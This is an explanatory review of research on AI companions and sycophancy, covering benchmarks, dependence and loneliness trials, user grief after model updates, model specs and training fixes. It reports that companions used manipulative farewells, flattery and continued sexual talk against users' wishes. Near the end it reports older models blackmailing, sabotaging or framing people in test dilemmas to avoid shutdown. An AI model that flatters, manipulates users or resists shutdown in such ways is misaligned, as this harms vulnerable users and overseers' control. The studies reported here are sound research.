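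A second model checks each reply for four traits that reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation, and placing the AI above other people. It also checks for four that maintain boundaries: suggesting human contact, acknowledging that the AI can't replace a professional, explaining its limits as a program, and declining to play a human role.

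All four models in the original 2025 test reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, though none was a dedicated companion product. Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Phi-4 least. Placing the AI above people was the rarest of the reinforcing traits. Kaffee and colleagues warn that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable, but their detailed results vary by model. Claude 4 Sonnet set few boundaries with vulnerable users, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set considerably more.

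More recent models behave similarly. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied INTIMA's measures to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and compared them with human supporters in a public collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models agreed more than the supporters did and did more to keep the conversation going. Differences in placing the AI above other people were smaller and varied in direction.

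Kwok and colleagues also found that personal disclosures could affect replies after the conversation had moved on. In one test, a simulated student told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then talked only about schedules and coursework. Several messages later, the student mentioned needing to find a project's marking guide, and the model gave advice on what to do if searching for it caused another panic attack. Some users would find this thoughtful and others intrusive. The researchers did not ask any users for their reactions. A companion that kept returning to the claims handler's worst evening could make it harder for her to have an ordinary conversation about work.

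The largest recent test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), had ten current models talk with simulated teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six exchanges, which another model judged. In the part about emotional dependence, the models showed desirable behaviour, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, in 62.8% of the relevant conversations. They avoided harmful behaviour, such as claiming to love the user or undermining other relationships, in only 35.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided harmful behaviour most often, at 59.7%.

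Models avoided inviting the user to continue or return in only 1.7% of conversations. This may partly reflect a strict criterion, since an ordinary offer of further help could count as an invitation. They avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3% of conversations, and their use of them in the rest is harder to explain as routine politeness.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to keep pushing and to change tactics if the model resisted. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, at first distinguished between its replies and a sister's understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The benchmark also tests models without the memory or instructions that a companion app would add. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that the benchmark measures what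 models write, not whether anyone becomes dependent.

These conversations are difficult to judge, partly because flattery resembles attachment-building. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had Claude look for one-sided emotional bonds in 30 invented conversations. Claude classified all 30 correctly when all five checks had to agree. When a simple majority was enough, it wrongly flagged six of the ten conversations that were sycophantic but showed no such bond.

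Warmth can also hide a lack of real help. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores warmth and help separately, and models built for role-play rank near the bottom despite creating the most immersive experience. A company that chose a model by how absorbing its conversations felt could easily pick one of the least supportive.

None of these benchmarks follows a relationship over months. In November, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reported that a team at Carnegie Mellon University hopes to fill that gap. The researchers are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm to learn how relationships with chatbots changed over time. They are also developing simulated conversations in which they can vary the user's characteristics and the chatbot's behaviour. They want to identify when an attachment becomes unhealthy, so that a company could warn the user or change the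 chatbot's replies.

The project has not yet reported results. Court documents contain details that companies rarely share, but they cover cases that went badly enough for someone to sue, and the two sides may describe the same conversation very differently. Simulations can include relationships that went well, but simulated users can't become attached to anything.

### When the company changes the companion

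Attachment also gives a company power over its users, because the company can change or remove the companion whenever it likes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of what happened after two such changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic.

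De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

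The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the rise in negative posts. But we can't diagnose people from the language of their posts, and those who post about a chatbot are probably more attached than most users. Some may also have had few friends to begin with. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many customers grieved. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a broader analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, after which anxiety, grief and suicide-related language increased immediately on Reddit.

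Losing an AI companion seems to cause grief as well as annoyance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing other favourite products. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet.

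De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and he does not regard it as a problem in itself. But he sees a risk that a company's decisions can then hurt attached users. Attachment gives a company this power even if its app never sends manipulative messages. If the claims handler had come to rely on her companion's manner and its knowledge of her spring, she would find it hard to switch to a competitor, and would have to accept whatever the company did to the companion's price or personality.

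Users have some power too. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people try to preserve a companion by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another platform. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company made the model available again. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* covers a Syracuse University analysis of 1,482 #Keep4o posts. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but users protested mainly because OpenAI had switched models without giving them a choice.

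Having a choice seems to soften the loss of a companion. In an experiment reported in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), people whose companion turned colder were less likely to feel it had become someone else if they could switch back to the old one. They still mourned more than people whose companion had not changed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who end the relationship themselves tend to reach more closure, and that no platform had deliberately designed a way for such relationships to end.

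These reactions make sycophancy harder to fix. The GPT-5 update reduced harmful behaviour, but some of the people it was meant to protect experienced it as a loss. The longer a company waits to correct a flattering companion, the more people are likely to be attached to it by then. Restoring the old model respects their choice but exposes them to the flattery again.

### Design, training or role-play

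A companion might try to keep its user from leaving because the company designed it to, or because training on engagement rewarded that behavior without anyone planning it. It might also be playing a part in a drama the user started.

The evidence for deliberate design is strongest for the phone notifications, the limit on free messages and the payment page, which people at the company had to build because a language model can't create them by itself. These features don't prove that anyone wrote the jealous messages or intended quarrels to use up the free allowance. Flourish's result shows that an app can let people leave politely, and De Freitas and colleagues take it as evidence that a company's aims matter. But Flourish may also use a different model, different instructions or different training, and the audit can't show which of these made the difference.

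Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any, even though the company has described selecting replies that keep people chatting. This suggests that training on engagement is not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because Chai's account dates from 2023 and its competitors may train on engagement more heavily without publishing the details. General assistants also encourage users to keep talking, so the behaviour can arise without a companion company designing for it. Kaffee and colleagues attribute it to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, but they tested only finished models, so they could not compare behaviour before and after that training.

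Role-play accounts for some of the most alarming behaviour. The companion that threatened suicide was a character a user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the manipulative farewells may have come from how those characters were written. But Replika offers a single companion, and 31% of its farewells were still manipulative.

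Following the user's lead is a less convincing explanation. The scripted users in the audit had made only small talk before saying goodbye. In the interviews, two women told their companions to stop turning conversations sexual, and the companions carried on. Months of romantic conversation may have outweighed a single request, but the companions still went against what the women had clearly said they wanted.

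The available evidence can therefore show that a user did not ask for a behaviour, and that a company built the features around it. It can't show whether the behaviour comes from the company's written instructions or from training, because both can produce the same sentence. De Freitas and colleagues leave that question open. To answer it, researchers could run the same model with and without the company's instructions, or compare versions from before and after training on engagement. Either test would need the company's cooperation, or perhaps a court order. The answer would affect how quickly the company could fix the problem, since it can delete an instruction in minutes but may have to retrain the model to remove a learned behaviour.

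## What weeks and months of use do to dependence and relationships

If a companion that flatters its user or begs them to stay does harm, it does most of it over weeks and months. Researchers have followed chatbot users for two weeks to a year, and their results depend heavily on whether the researchers or the users decided how much each person used the chatbot. When researchers assign people to chatbots at random, later differences between the groups probably come from the chatbots. In surveys, people choose for themselves, and the heaviest users may have been lonelier to begin with.

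In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of talking with a chatbot, such as text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

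The trial can't show what caused the second result, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot heavily. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. If the claims handler writes to her companion twice a day during her worst fortnight at work, her use and her misery will rise together even if the companion has no effect on her. The first result is limited too, because every group had a chatbot. The trial compared different ways of using one, but it didn't compare use with no use.

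### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. At the high end, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and gradually disclosed more about itself. At the low end, it was formal and cold.

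The researchers set the dose inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through dozens of layers before the model produces a word. Using thousands of paired replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it, the team trained one further list of numbers, a steering vector. (Here "steering" refers to the model and not to the user.) Adding the vector to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

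new activations = original activations + λ × vector

The trial set the steering strength with a multiplier, λ, which took five values from −1 (most distant) through 0 (the unaltered model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). It used steering rather than written instructions, which are simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, those with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered ones.

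In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population, agreed to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy, and gave half of them a model that had access to summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

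The table gives average differences between groups, in points on 100-point scales except in the last row.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model against distant model | Emotional topics against policy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Found the AI likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Found the AI helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Felt the AI understood them | +10.3 | +3.5 |
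| Relied on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after the month (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Addiction research separates liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Something similar happened in the trial. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging and the distant ones more engaging.

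Participants' desire to keep talking to the AI lasted better. Each Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and those with relationship-seeking models were about 6 points sadder on average. This sadness grew over the month in every group, and faster with the friendlier models, even though people felt less and less understood. But most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect the parting more than a steady build-up.

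At the end, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. On average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the distant ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of those people felt worse afterwards.

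Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of participants. For another 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. Relationship-seeking models made this pattern more common than distant ones did, with one extra case for every 23 people who used them. There was one extra case for every 11 people who used a relationship-seeking model to discuss emotional topics, compared with people who used a distant model to discuss policy.

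People's ratings change for many reasons, so some participants would have been in that 23% whatever the chatbot did. The comparison between groups is better evidence. Even so, feeling sadder about losing a chatbot one enjoys less is much milder than being unable to stop using it. The trial ended when participants lost access, so it didn't measure how long the sadness lasted.

After the month of conversations, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) showed no detectable difference between people who used the friendly models and those who used the distant ones, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. Social health (loneliness and contact with other people) didn't clearly change either. The friendlier models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the weeks.

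People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. The emotional conversations don't seem to have hurt them, since they did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the time would have done more good spent on something else. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

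### What the friendliness trial means for ordinary assistants

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which asked whether people had acted on the AI's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone debating rail policy gets little advice to act on. Still, the gap between topics grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. The claims handler could come to rely on a businesslike assistant that never jokes or claims to have feelings, simply because she brings it her troubles.

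Memory had little effect, which is surprising because memory profiles made models more agreeable in several of the tests described earlier. Participants noticed the memory, rating the AI's apparent recall of past conversations at 84 out of 100 with summaries and 33 without. But it didn't make the AI more likeable or engaging, and it had no effect on well-being. Kirk and colleagues point out that a friendly manner alone gave people some impression of being remembered, which may have left less for real memory to add.

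Appeal and attachment both peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model behaved like a dose of 0.28, and the average score was rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers who adjust a model's warmth by testing first impressions would therefore move towards the dose at which people became most attached. They would also overestimate how much people will like the result a month later, because friendly models look best at first.

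An important limitation of the trial is that the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered. Some of the participants' attachment may therefore have come from the model's agreement rather than its jokes or invented feelings.

### Three weeks of agreement

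In five experiments on close relationships, with a total of 3,075 people, Ibrahim and colleagues varied only how much GPT-4o agreed with users and kept its tone the same. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. Because ordinary models already tend to do this, the researchers made a neutral version by using the model a second time to remove validating language from each reply. A third version, used in two of the experiments, challenged the user.

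People said they wanted emotional support and reassurance about their own worth much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when a separate group talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot about a real problem, the sycophantic one gave them a good deal more of both, though it was no better at giving information.

A single conversation with a chatbot also changed how people approached talking to someone they knew. Participants named a person they would normally go to about a problem, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were larger for friends and family than for romantic partners. After an evening of sympathy from her companion,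 the claims handler might not call her sister, though she would probably still talk to her husband.

In the three-week main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three chatbots or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about subjects such as relationships, careers and habits. By the end, people still preferred advice from friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

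These effects are small. The gap between the two averages, divided by how much individuals vary (a measure called d), was 0.19 for advice and 0.20 for satisfaction. A d of 0.20 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The sycophantic AI didn't reduce the time people spent with others, but it did narrow the gap between how understood they felt by other people and by the AI. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. People didn't feel significantly less understood by others than before, so their friends may have seemed disappointing mainly in comparison with the AI.

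The experiment has several limitations. The topics all involved a questionable plan or action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement would be most likely to matter. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one. People without any AI didn't complete the weekly surveys that measured it, so the experiment can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less satisfied than no chatbot. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations, so they were a poor substitute for a companion. A companion with memory might have a larger effect, although the null results for memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial give some reason to doubt it.

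In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, talking to the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than talking to the neutral one did. This fits the earlier suspicion that the critical AI caused part of the difference in willingness to apologise that Cheng and colleagues found.

In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose which to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave more useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly lower demand for extra sycophancy, but the two results are compatible because the neutral version here lacked even a chatbot's usual validation.

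### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Nobody has randomly assigned people to a companion for a year, so the evidence at that length comes from surveys. The largest, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. They reported four times, at four-month intervals, how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation, company or advice on life decisions.

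When people felt more isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows which change came first, but it was not an experiment, so something else could have caused both changes. For example, a slowly failing friendship could lead someone to use a chatbot in spring and leave them lonelier by summer, even if the chatbot had no effect.

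Folk and Dunn tried to allow for such causes by asking about major events. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that none of these events predicted more chatbot use, not even breakups, which did tend to precede a loss of social connection. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but people can become lonely without any event that a survey would list.

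The finding that chatbot use predicted later isolation also depended on the measure, which was a single question. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures something closer to a stable trait, which four months of chatting would hardly change. That is plausible, but the difference between the two results may also be partly chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

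Hedrih reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys and about a third completed only one or two. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given time, and average use did not change significantly over the year. This is some evidence that people who start talking to a chatbot don't generally need more and more of it, though the average could stay flat even if a few people's use kept climbing.

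### Confiding in a companion

Psychologists generally find that people who confide in friends are closer to them and better off. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same was true of AI companions by surveying 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

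Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Nearly 93% of those who donated chats had at least one companionship-related conversation. People don't always recognise, or don't like to say, that they use a chatbot for company.

People who said they used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. Among those other users, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. Among companionship users, the estimated increase was 0.31 points smaller, or almost exactly zero, so heavier users in this group reported about the same well-being as lighter ones.

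Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, those more willing to share personal matters had slightly higher well-being (0.08 points per standard deviation), but among companionship users, those more willing had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). This difference was significant when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, but not when they classified them by how they described their chatbot.

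An alternative explanation is that people in distress have more to confide. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18% were about suicidal thoughts. A person writing about those things was probably unhappy before opening the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which a survey taken at one moment can't confirm or rule out.

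Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents the results more boldly. It quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the study did not measure whether anyone became lonelier.

The findings on isolated users are also more mixed than the headline result suggests. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and companionship use did not measurably offset their lower well-being. But for chatbot use in general, the coefficients imply that intense use was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with small social networks. The associated increase was about 0.36 points for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points for someone whose network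 was one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human friends, but it is equally consistent with heavy use partly making up for having few friends.

### Trials that found benefits

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, the wellness app that, in the audit of companion farewells, politely let people leave. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Students check in with a chatbot called Sunnie, which talks with them briefly and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone.

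By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, but somewhat faster among app users, who also gained resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the benefits were only narrowly statistically significant, and the researchers measured many outcomes.

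The students on the waiting list got nothing, so part of the benefit may have come from receiving attention or expecting to feel better. The company also had a stake in the result, and two of the researchers work for it and sit on its board. Julian De Freitas, who led the audit of farewells, advises the company and owns shares in it. The college staff who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

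A chatbot that only listens seems to do less for loneliness than another person does. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a random student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

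Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kindness can't explain the difference. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, which a chatbot doesn't allow. The student they texted could also become a friend on campus. The trial gives no evidence that the chatbot harmed anyone. First-year students also have plenty of people around them, while someone housebound might have no fellow student to text.

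*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People with a stronger wish to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. The experiment didn't control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this part of the result is a correlation.

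The most encouraging result for human relationships comes from another of Dunn's experiments, described by the Association for Psychological Science. People thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with an AI while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the chatbot's optimistic tone did not leave them more disappointed with how it went. The claims handler could use her companion to work out how to raise the mortgage with her husband, and then talk to him about it.

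Flourish and the practice conversations both directed users towards other people, while Sam acted as a friend itself. This may be why the first two helped with relationships and Sam did not, but the three trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others of 12 studies of chatbots and social robots. The reviewers concluded that people form bonds with these systems that matter to them, but that none of the evidence demonstrated true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

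The reviewers define attachment and problematic use strictly. In attachment theory, being attached to someone means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, feeling secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Enjoying someone's company or talking to them often isn't enough. The claims handler turns to her companion when she is upset, but that meets only one of the four criteria. Use is problematic only if a person loses control of it, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite real harm.

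By these standards, many alarming findings show less than their papers' titles suggest. Kirk and colleagues' sadness measure relates to separation and their reliance measure relates to seeking support, but neither establishes a bond with all four functions. Kirk and colleagues themselves say activities that displace healthier ones may be a better comparison than drugs or gambling.

Some positive findings also fall short of the strict definitions. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of the surveyed students who used Replika reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results don't show that Replika made them less lonely or served as a secure base.

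The review is not strong evidence that attachment or addiction never occurs. It covers work from 2010 to 2025, so some of its studies concern robots and scripted chatbots far less capable of conversation than current models. Dolan notes that the records of the original literature search were lost, and that the reviewers had to check and partly rebuild their list of sources, which they do not claim is complete. The studies also could not have found addiction if they never measured its defining features.

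A person who doesn't meet a clinical definition of addiction can still lose the habit of deciding for themselves. None of the trials described here tested for that directly, for example by taking the chatbot away for a week and watching how people coped with ordinary decisions.

### Average users and heavy users

In the trials, most effects on relationships and attachment were small, usually a few points out of 100 or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They weren't confined to people who seem vulnerable. In their three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

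Isolated people could still suffer most, because the trials had everyone use a chatbot for roughly the same amount of time. Outside a trial, people decide how much to use one, and those who feel isolated or have few close ties tend to seek more companionship from chatbots. Even if each conversation affects them no more than it affects anyone else, they have more conversations and fewer friends to offset the effects. An experiment with fixed ten-minute sessions can't detect this. It also can't show the effects of several hours of use a day, which researchers could hardly assign in good conscience. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help or harm people who are already severely lonely.

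How the effects change over longer periods is equally uncertain. The claims handler has had about eighty conversations since January, or three to four a week. This is close to the pace in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, but she has continued for roughly seven times as long. In that experiment, the shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then held steady, while the feeling of being understood by it was still growing at the end.

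Extending such trends can easily mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of each week rose by about 0.6 points a week faster at the highest dose than with the unaltered model. Over a year, that would add about 32 points out of 100. But most of the rise came in the final week, and participants enjoyed talking to the AI less as the trial went on, so some might have lost interest before the year was out.

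## What reduces the risk: training, product design and law

A company can reduce sycophancy and dependence by training its model differently or by changing the app around it. Governments have begun to require some of these changes, mostly to protect children. Researchers have tested the training methods more thoroughly than the product features, but they haven't tested either over the year or more that someone might use a companion.

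### Written rules for the assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a description of how their assistants should behave and use it in training, but written rules have little effect if training rewards something else. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant", and could politely push back on requests that ran counter to the user's best interests. Two months later, the company released the GPT-4o update, which flattered people despite this guidance.

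OpenAI's Model Spec also forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as steering. That seems to describe a companion that keeps mentioning the claims handler's bad Mondays and never her good weeks, although a habit left over from training isn't really an agenda. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people. It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

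In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Claude can give emotional support to people who rely on it, while helping them find support elsewhere. To detect manipulation, Anthropic suggests asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This should catch a hidden sales pitch, but it may miss a slant that only shows across many conversations, because the model may see nothing to disclose in the current one.

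The companies differ most on whose wishes should count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, in which the model follows the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users even when some people might disagree with the result. The company gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons. Anthropic gives more weight to what the user would later endorse, which protects the claims handler from what she wants at eleven o'clock but requires the model to guess what she will think in a month. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, is aware that this could become paternalistic. "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic," she says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The two documents would probably lead to similar answers most of the time. Both would let the assistant bring up the mortgage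 before drafting her resignation letter.

### Training small models not to give in

Sycophancy is easier to train away when researchers can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten failures, including sycophancy. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. For sycophancy, the agents tried to stop Qwen3.5-2B from abandoning the truth for a belief the user had stated.

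The agents worked to improve a score on several public tests, including one built from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.65 has closed 30% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. A method therefore couldn't score well by fixing factual answers if it left the model just as likely to excuse people in quarrels.

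For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the small model on its own better answers. Typically, the model first answers a question that doesn't reveal the user's opinion, and is then trained to give the same answer when the user states a wrong belief. This works only if the model can already give the better answer, which it often can on factual questions. The better answer is less clear when someone is wondering whether to resign.

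The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, that test used questions containing false assumptions and a user who kept pushing back. The gains also held on larger models, and the trained models behaved better on almost every failure in improvised conversations of up to five turns. Optimising for a single test didn't produce gains that carried over, so a company that relies on one sycophancy benchmark may improve its score on that benchmark without reducing sycophancy elsewhere.

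The improvement on sycophancy was far from complete. When the researchers reran the experiment to see which parts of their setup mattered, the full setup closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another. The agents also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers, but each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

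Side effects are a bigger concern for companions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but they could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following fell somewhat in all ten cases. Other researchers have found that training against sycophancy can make a model less likely to revise its answer when the user is right. None of the three checks measures this, so a companion that ignored the news of the manager's apology could pass them all.

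### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train a model on the claims handler's eightieth conversation in advance, so training has to carry over to situations it didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a different failure. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown.

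The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why to refuse, it fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Although the model never faced the dilemma itself, the training improved its own conduct, and it also did better than the other versions on a broader audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice, and when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

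Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs helped too. It cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

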